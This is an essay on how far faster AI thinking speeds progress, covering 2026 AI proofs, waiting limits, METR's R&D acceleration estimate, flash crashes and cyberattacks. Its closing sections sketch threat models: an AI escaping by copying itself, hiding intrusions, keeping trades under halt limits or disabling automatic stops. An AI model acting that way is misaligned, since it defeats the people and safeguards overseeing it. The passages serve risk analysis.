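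Other proofs seem to owe more to breadth of knowledge. The same release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which the model wrote up in a 199-page paper. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that the proof uses many things people had "toyed with" but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Mental capacity may be the most important of these, because few people have mastered all the fields such a proof draws on, while a model has read about every one of them.

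### Fermat in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in a 129-page paper. In 2024 Buzzard began leading a community effort to translate the proof into Lean, which he expected to take years. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that Buzzard laughed in April 2026 when someone asked whether AI would help.

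Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that it worked largely autonomously, writing 13 million lines of Lean, or about 14 lines a second on average, and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. The code is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library that Lean's users have built up over the years. It is so long partly because Claude had to prove earlier results in Lean that Wiles could cite.

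Computational Complexity calls this kind of expansion the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. In a later project, the company Axiom Math used agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry, from about 7,654 pages into 16 million lines, according to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. That is about 2,100 lines a page, so if a page holds 40 lines of text, the factor is roughly 50.

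This work depended mostly on the speed and number of the agents. Mathematicians had already supplied the ideas, and the job was unusually easy to divide among agents. In Anthropic's record of the run (2026), the unit of work is a "card", a single theorem statement that is added to a shared network and proved later. One agent can therefore use a statement while another is still proving it. A chain of a thousand theorems that took people decades to discover in order becomes a thousand separate tasks once all the statements are known. Even so, Claude needed several attempts to complete the whole proof.

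Axiom Math did something similar in October for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages, spread over many papers. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, translated it into Lean in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Hardly anyone could have held the whole proof in mind. People no longer have to take it on trust, but the Lean version gave them few new ideas. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard said much the same of the Fermat project, that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

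### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and a standard formula gives about 78,628, an error of 130. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, as the count extends to larger numbers, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for a limit of a million.

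In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had made progress on a related question about primes. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* said the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. On November 20 Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, along with a generalised version that covers a wider family of functions. The note linked to 17 million lines of Lean, which two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the next day.

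The search had taken about six weeks, and one independent program checked the result in 28 minutes.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Bartosz Naskręcki, 2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first, which contains nearly all the difficulty, establishes a limit on certain sums over primes. The second uses well-understood analysis to turn that limit into a statement about the zeta function, whose zeros control the primes. The third completes the proof by symmetry.

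Part of that stage relies on the fact that a whole number divisible by a large number must itself be large, unless it is zero. For example, a multiple of 1,000 strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero. The proof builds far more elaborate objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large, which forces strong conclusions about the primes. To get enough divisibility, it applies an operation called a theta lift many times in a row. Each lift carries a highly symmetric function from one setting to another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, or about a thousand when *X* is a million. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as one that would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

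It is the clearest example from 2026 of a step that an expert would not have thought to take. But Alpöge did a lot to make it possible. He noticed that an argument in OpenAI's October release resembled a famous method for a simpler version of the problem, and he guided Claude towards a setting where a similar trick might work. Claude then "far outpaced" him. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a very skilful jockey on a very fast horse, a remark that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* takes from The New York Times.

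### How readable the proof is

At first nobody could read the proof. Buzzard, who helped verify it, said that "we just don't know what the proof is". Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered much of the mathematics around it and that the Lean code was "full of garbage". His note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called the figure a joke.

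More than 99% of the first version of the proof turned out to be unnecessary. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, some 230 times shorter. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that six separate kernels accepted the shorter version. The first version was therefore a wasteful route in almost exactly the sense of the original argument, but the waste hardly mattered, because machines could write, check and then trim the proof within weeks.

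Explanations for people have come more slowly than shorter code. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hardest estimate to 13 hypotheses stated in classical terms, none of which it fully proves. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, that also relied heavily on AI and that no independent person had fully reviewed by the start of December. On December 2, Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gave a short derivation that leaves one key arithmetic bound unproved.

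Two weeks after the announcement, specialists could follow the plan of the proof but not all of the hardest part. This rapid progress makes the proof look more like a badly organised human argument than like the 549-move chess ending, for which nobody has found a plan.

Mathematicians disagree about what they have gained. Tao said they had "learned almost nothing mathematically" and compared the method to strip-mining, according to *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* in The New Indian Express. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* in Hindustan Times quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that proving a result and understanding it are now quite different things, and that "the work on RH can begin". James Maynard of Oxford thought it was too early to say how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques.

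The AI proof cannot show that some answers lie permanently beyond human thought, because people might have found a proof without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of a proof, more than 900 pages long. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, using a completely different approach. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo says it is not fit for submission. If the draft holds up, people were able to prove the hypothesis themselves, and AI did so sooner. Even if it fails, people might still have succeeded later.

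### Ten thousand agents

The most informative figures come from a run on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On September 8 OpenAI published a proof that a fluid obeying them can reach infinite speed. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* reports that about 10,000 agents worked at the same time and reached the solution in 88 hours, then formalised it in another 17. They wrote 130 billion tokens, which would take a typist producing one word a second about 3,000 years.

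Very little of this advantage came from the speed of any single agent. If all the tokens were produced during the 88-hour search, each agent averaged about 41 a second, slower than an ordinary chatbot service but about 12 times as fast as a person speaks. The agents could pass results to one another, but no chain of reasoning could be longer than one agent could write in 88 hours, which is about 13 million tokens, or 1,100 hours of continuous speech. That is roughly half a working year, and many mathematicians have thought about a single problem for longer.

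This rough comparison suggests that a person could complete the longest chain of steps the proof needed. The 10,000 agents could explore many approaches at once, and each knew far more mathematics than most specialists. A human idea may also have helped. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleges, according to Scientific American, that OpenAI took on the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denies this.

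### How many problems the machines failed to solve

It is hard to judge ability from a list of successes without knowing the number of attempts. When OpenAI published its ten August results, it said each had cost less than $2,000 in tokens. Willison pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

OpenAI's October release came much closer to a proper sample. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9%. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, which leaves roughly 400 for people to check by reading.

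A success rate of 9% would be astonishing for a person, since specialists had tried and failed to solve many of these problems. But the model made no reported progress on about 3,600 others, and a model far beyond people at everything in mathematics should have done better. The number of attempts clearly mattered, because no university could put someone on 4,000 problems at once. Tao had predicted something like this in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, where he expected AI to work through thousands of conjectures and solve many of them, including a few famous ones.

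An earlier experiment shows that working through many problems can produce new results without great insight into any one of them. In 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by trial and error, on 67 problems. It slightly beat the best known result on 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. AlphaEvolve's advantage was that it produced dozens of them without requiring dozens of experts.

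The Riemann proof is harder to dismiss as a lucky pick, because people had named the problem in advance. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky calls it the one mathematical result people had singled out as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Few expected it so soon. Tao had suggested 2050 about five weeks before the announcement, and a forecasting site still forecast 2035 in the final week. So AI can solve at least one problem people chose for its difficulty, although P versus NP, another such problem, remains open.

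Outsiders could judge the role of speed much better if companies published complete records of their searches, including the failed attempts and the computing power used. For most of the year's results, the public has little more than the proof. But Anthropic has released a log of the Fermat run that includes passages of Claude's reasoning, and Claude's August paper on the zeta function (2026) has an appendix on how Claude found the result. OpenAI published its ten August results with the model's own account of its thinking, which may not match how it actually reasoned.

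Success in mathematics may also not carry over to subjects where software can't check the results. Software can't certify a drug or a new material whose workings nobody can explain, for example. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Computer programs are the closest thing to proofs, but even they have been expensive to check. De Moura recalls that at Microsoft, proving a program had no bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so engineers did this only for critical software such as cryptography. AI may bring that cost down.

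## Where fast thought must wait for the world

A computer can search for a proof without waiting for anything outside the data centre, but testing a drug requires giving it to patients and waiting for them to respond, which they do no sooner when a machine thinks quickly. Nearly all practical work mixes thinking with this kind of waiting, and a faster mind shortens only the thinking.

### The arithmetic of waiting

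Let *w* be the share of a task's time that goes on waiting, and *s* the speed-up factor on everything else. A task that used to take one unit of time now takes *w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*, so:

total gain = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

Suppose a ten-week project consists of nine weeks of thinking and one week of waiting for cells to grow, which makes *w* 10%. A machine that thinks a billion times faster than a person finishes the thinking in about 5 milliseconds, but it still waits a week for the cells, so the whole project goes only ten times faster.

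| Share of waiting | Gain at 100 times human speed | At 10,000 times | At a billion times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 99 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

If waiting takes up a share *w* of a task, the gain can never exceed 1/*w*. When *w* is small, a machine that thinks 1/*w* times faster than people already gets about half of that maximum, and any further speed can at most double its gain. For a task with 1% waiting, it therefore hardly matters whether machines think ten thousand or a billion times faster than people.

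This is Amdahl's law with waiting in place of the steps that must happen in order. It assumes the amount of waiting stays the same. A fast thinker might find a way to do the job with less waiting, and much of the dispute about AI and science is over how often that would happen.

### Thinking without experiment

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. That would require many more experiments, which take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. He adds that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

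Kelly accepts that simulations will speed up science, but he sees two limits. First, a simulation can run faster than the thing it represents only by leaving something out. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. Second, researchers have to check the simulation against the real thing, which moves at its own pace.

Models leave things out, but this is often harmless. Astronomers can calculate centuries of planetary motion in moments because they ignore nearly everything about the planets except their masses, positions and speeds. Omissions are riskier in biology, where researchers often do not know what a model can safely ignore.

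Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He doubts that this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would transform the world within days, but he also rejects the view that it would add very little. How much extra intelligence helps depends on what else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

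- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machinery run at their own pace, and one experiment often depends on the result of another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so small errors in measuring them soon ruin a forecast.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments can slow down or block an advance that works technically.
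- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Chaos is an especially hard limit to overcome. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten doublings, or 20 days. If computers can already finish the calculation in time, thinking faster about the old measurements would not extend the forecast at all.

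Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of the other limits eventually. For instance, if animal experiments are too slow, an AI might invent a way to learn the same things from cells in a dish. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) puts more weight than he does on human imperfections and on legal and institutional constraints, which a better laboratory technique would not remove.

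### The falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that a lack of data would not hold back a fast mind for long. In the story, stars begin to flicker, one each second, and each flicker carries one bit. After about a month and a half, people have received some four million bits, which encode a picture. Another picture follows every ten years. A civilisation with thousands of potential Einsteins uses the time between pictures to work out what kind of space they show, and by the third picture it has a good theory of how objects move there.

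The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim creatures who are running our universe as a simulation. People study their psychology, get access to their computer network, learn from their physics papers and finally trick one of them into building machines. By then people have had half a billion years, but only three days have passed for the senders, who suspect nothing.

Those figures imply a speed-up of about 60 billion times, far above the estimates for real machines. At a speed-up of 10,000 times, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares later gave for existing hardware, the fast side would get 82 years of thinking time in three days. The people in the story also rely on the senders' experiments, so they don't work by thought alone.

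Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell far short of using data efficiently. In theory, each bit of data can be expected to rule out up to half of the remaining possibilities, so a few million bits could pick out one possibility from an enormous number. He claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, at least as one hypothesis, by the third video frame of a falling apple.

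A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that the frames would not contain the necessary evidence. The gravity between two apples half a metre apart is billions of times weaker than the force of a gentle breeze on one of them. A video would show the apples falling side by side without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence that objects do not attract each other. A longer video would add little, because frame 2,001 mostly repeats what the first 20 frames showed.

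Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but only with special equipment that shut out wind and vibration. The evidence that favoured relativity over Newton's theory came from precise observations of Mercury and photographs of a solar eclipse. titotal reveals at the end of the essay that its pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics made without any theory of gravity, so nobody could have deduced relativity from them.

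The two writers are partly discussing different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that the machine would think of the theory, while titotal argues that the machine would have no good reason to believe it. A correct theory is of little use until it can be singled out from countless other possibilities, which may take a new observation.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, adds that even when the data determine an answer, working it out may take an impractical number of steps. A mind can skip steps only by reusing knowledge it already has. Real AI systems have a lot of this knowledge because they learn from much of what people have published, including Cavendish's results. How far they could get without new experiments depends on how much people have overlooked in existing data.

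Amodei notes that biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He thinks that people could make hundreds of comparable discoveries by making the right connections, and that many of these discoveries do not depend on one another. Much of the historical delay in discoveries of this kind came from waiting for someone to have the idea, and faster thinking could shorten that wait.

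### Choosing better experiments

Careful thought can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 chemicals has a certain effect, and each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time could take 85 years. A researcher who starts with a mixture of 512 chemicals can rule out half of the remaining candidates with each test and finish in ten months.

An even better plan takes only one month. The researcher gives each chemical a ten-digit binary number and prepares ten mixtures, one for each digit. Each mixture contains all the chemicals whose number has a one in that position. The ten tests run at the same time, and together the results give the number of the right chemical.

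In this example, planning cuts the waiting a thousandfold without making any single experiment faster. The savings are usually smaller, because real chemicals interfere with one another and real tests give false results. Current systems are also better at carrying out a plan than at deciding what to pursue. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose.

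Forethought argues that advanced AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. The argument depends more on the number of AI researchers than on how fast each one thinks. In 2025 Forethought estimated that human research effort was growing by about 4% a year. Companies were adding enough chips each year to run 2.5 times as many copies of a model, and better efficiency let each chip run ten times as many, so the potential number of AI workers was growing about 25-fold a year. If that continued after AI matched the whole human research effort, total research effort would grow enormously every year.

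Making a century of technological progress in a decade would require a tenfold speedup. According to the waiting formula, this is possible only if waiting takes up no more than 10% of the time that progress now requires. Waiting seems to take up more than that in drug development and particle physics, where Forethought also expects less acceleration than in mathematics or computer science. Many AI researchers could reduce the waiting by running experiments in parallel, but only if someone built the laboratories.

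### Research at Anthropic

AI research is a useful test case because it falls between mathematics and biology. Researchers have to wait for experiments, but the experiments run on computers. Kelly used the field as an example, arguing that thinking about intelligence would not be enough to create better minds.

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate had risen 1.9-fold. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed around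 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate was very uncertain.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the most capable internal model thought, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence.

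The waiting formula could reconcile the two figures. If AI made everything except waiting 12 times faster and the total gain was 1.9, then waiting was 48% of the original work, and even an infinitely fast AI could raise the total gain only to 2.1. But if employees were working only 2.5 times faster, waiting was 21% of the original work and the maximum gain is nearly five. A company with a measured gain of 1.9 could therefore be close to its limit or still able to go much faster.

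Other evidence suggests that the employees' estimates were too high. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people reported that AI made them about three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One possible reason is that people use AI for extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the effect from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a standard economic model that gives equal weight to coding and to everything else a researcher does, that increase multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

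Research also needs computing power for experiments, so the company's progress speeds up less than its researchers do. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that the rate of progress grows as the 0.55 power of the researchers' speed. If researchers work 2.8 times as fast, progress is then about 1.8 times as fast, which is close to the increase METR measured. The agreement may be partly luck, since some of the extra code is probably wordy or barely useful. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's conclusions.

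Unlike the waiting formula, Greenblatt's rule sets no limit on how much faster progress can get. It implies that researchers 10,000 times faster would make progress about 160 times faster with the same computing power, presumably because they would get more out of each experiment. Under the waiting formula, they would need just as many experiments as before. The figures from 2026 come from far smaller speed-ups, so they cannot show which is right at such speeds.

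METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this result, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* suggests that simply extending the trend could put fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Outsiders cannot easily check either view, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that removing the evidence made METR's work harder to check, but said the details might show other companies how to go faster.

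### Why the economy has changed slowly

Very capable AI has had much less dramatic effects outside AI companies. The economist Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion in 2026 that AI was solving problems mathematicians had failed to solve, yet most people lived much as before. Productivity growth was fairly strong but not amazing, and long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than it had a decade earlier.

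Smith discusses two explanations. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks, such as governance problems. Others suspect that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. The AI researcher François Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, because once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, little is left to improve. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chance plays such a large part in events like elections that trained people already forecast them about as well as anyone could.

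If bottlenecks explain the slow growth so far, large effects may arrive late, as they did with electricity. American factories took about 40 years after the first power stations opened to reorganise production around electric motors. But if the cause is diminishing returns, faster thinking will add little even after people remove every bottleneck. Both can be true in different parts of the economy, so we can't tell from slow growth so far how much AI will eventually change.

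Smith thinks AI could greatly increase productivity even if it never becomes much cleverer than people, partly because it can handle so much data so quickly. The mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. Nobody could write down exactly how Zeiss makes them, because the knowledge consists of small tricks that many employees use, often without realising it.

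An AI connected to sensors throughout a factory might pick up such tricks and keep suggesting improvements. But the factory would still have to try each one, so the speed of its machinery would limit how fast it could improve.

### Markets at machine speed

Some activities, such as mathematics and financial trading, involve almost no waiting. A failed proof attempt harms nobody, but trading is riskier because a program can act on a decision within a fraction of a second.

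At 2:32 pm on May 6, 2010, an American investment company's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to keep its sales at 9% of the trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and then began rapidly trading them with each other. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

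The crash spread to individual shares. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. A few shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Prices had largely recovered by 3 pm, but regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation of the "flash crash".

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital began using new software that its staff had installed on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained old code, which the new orders reactivated. That code kept sending orders to the market because it no longer tracked which ones had been filled. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill just 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million, or about $170,000 a second.

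Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. The engineers who later tried to fix the problem did not have enough time to understand it. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old code on those servers too.

None of these programs was intelligent by any ordinary standard, so speed can cause serious damage without intelligence. Many similar events are much shorter. In 2013 Neil Johnson and colleagues reported 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. They noted that even a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that a position is in trouble.

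### Attacks and repairs

Computer attacks can also spread faster than people can respond. In January 2003, a program called Slammer began copying itself between computers. The number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes Slammer had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many people had not installed it.

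Attackers now start using newly found flaws much sooner. The security company Mandiant estimated that they started an average of 63 days after a fix was released in 2018 and 2019, but five days after in 2023. Its later averages are negative because many attacks begin before a fix exists. Another security company, VulnCheck, studied flaws that it first learned attackers were using in the first half of 2025. Attackers had started using about a third of them on or before the day they became public.

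Repairs take longer. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws it examined in devices that connect their networks to the internet during the year, and that the median repair took 32 days. Much of that delay comes after a fix has been found, because organisations have to learn that it exists, test it and find a time to install it without interrupting their work.

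### Finding out afterwards

A machine thinking 10,000 times as fast as a person could do the equivalent of 50 minutes of human thinking in the 0.3 seconds before a person could react. People need far longer than their reaction time to understand an unfamiliar event and agree on what to do. When an event doesn't require the machine to wait for the outside world, people may not learn of it until it is over.

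Learning about a disaster afterwards is not much help if the damage can't be undone. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can take back the release of a pathogen or the launch of a missile, and people might not be able to regain control of an AI system that had escaped its developer by copying itself.

However, most ways of causing a physical catastrophe involve waiting. Building weapons takes materials and factories, and a disease takes time to spread. The delays that slow medical research also give people a chance to notice these preparations and stop them. But an AI could break into computer systems and hide what it was doing before the slow part began. People would then have much less time to respond than the physical delay suggests, because they might not know anything had started.

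Much smaller speed-ups can be dangerous when people have to make difficult decisions. Forethought imagines the twentieth century happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if American leaders had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

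### Equally fast defenders

Defenders can use fast machines too. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them. They submitted repairs in 45 minutes on average. Such systems can monitor a network all the time and respond before a person reads a warning.

If attackers and defenders speed up their thinking equally, the side that spends less time waiting gains more. Suppose a company needs one day to write a fix for a flaw and 31 days to test and install it. A machine that writes the fix instantly shortens the repair only from 32 days to 31. If an attacker needs five days of almost pure thinking to exploit the same flaw, a machine 10,000 times faster could do it in less than a minute.

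Defenders can shorten their wait. Many phones and web browsers already install updates automatically, and developers can use AI to find flaws before they release a program. Defenders don't have to race attackers to patch a flaw that was fixed before release, which is one of the best reasons to give them early access to powerful models. They gain less when the equipment is old and nobody updates it.

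Faster repairs also carry risks. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand, which sometimes took days. Slower testing might have caught the error, but it also leaves real flaws open for longer.

Fast defences can also react to one another in unintended ways, as the trading programs did in 2010. This would be especially dangerous with weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. If a machine had been in charge of responding immediately, he would have had no time to question the report.

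### Automatic stops

An automatic stop can act without working out what is happening, because it only has to detect that some measurement has crossed a limit. During the flash crash, a safety rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures contracts for five seconds, less time than any committee would need to meet and make a decision. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price soon began to recover.

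Knight Capital had no such stop. The firm had set a $2 million limit for the account in which the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. The account ended up with positions worth billions of dollars.

Trading halts can fail or cause new problems. The five-second pause in 2010 applied only to the futures, and many individual shares kept falling after it. Regulators later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares, but nearly 1,300 of these pauses on August 24, 2015 made it hard for traders to work out what some investment funds were worth. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day if prices fell by 7%. The markets closed early twice in the first four days, and regulators suspended the rule. Many observers thought it had made the falls worse by encouraging investors to sell before trading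 stopped.

Automatic stops are harder to rely on against an intelligent opponent. A market can halt trading when prices move too far, but an AI that knew the limit could keep the price changes from its trades just below it, or try to disable the halt first. Stopping a system can also be dangerous when people depend on it continuously. Pausing a market for five seconds does little harm, but cutting off a hospital's computers or a city's electricity could kill people.

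After a stop, people still have to find out what happened and decide whether it is safe to restart. American stock markets pause for 15 minutes after a large fall in prices. In that time, a machine running at 10,000 times human speed could do more than three months of thinking. If the stop blocked its actions but left it running, the machine would have far more time to prepare than the people in charge.
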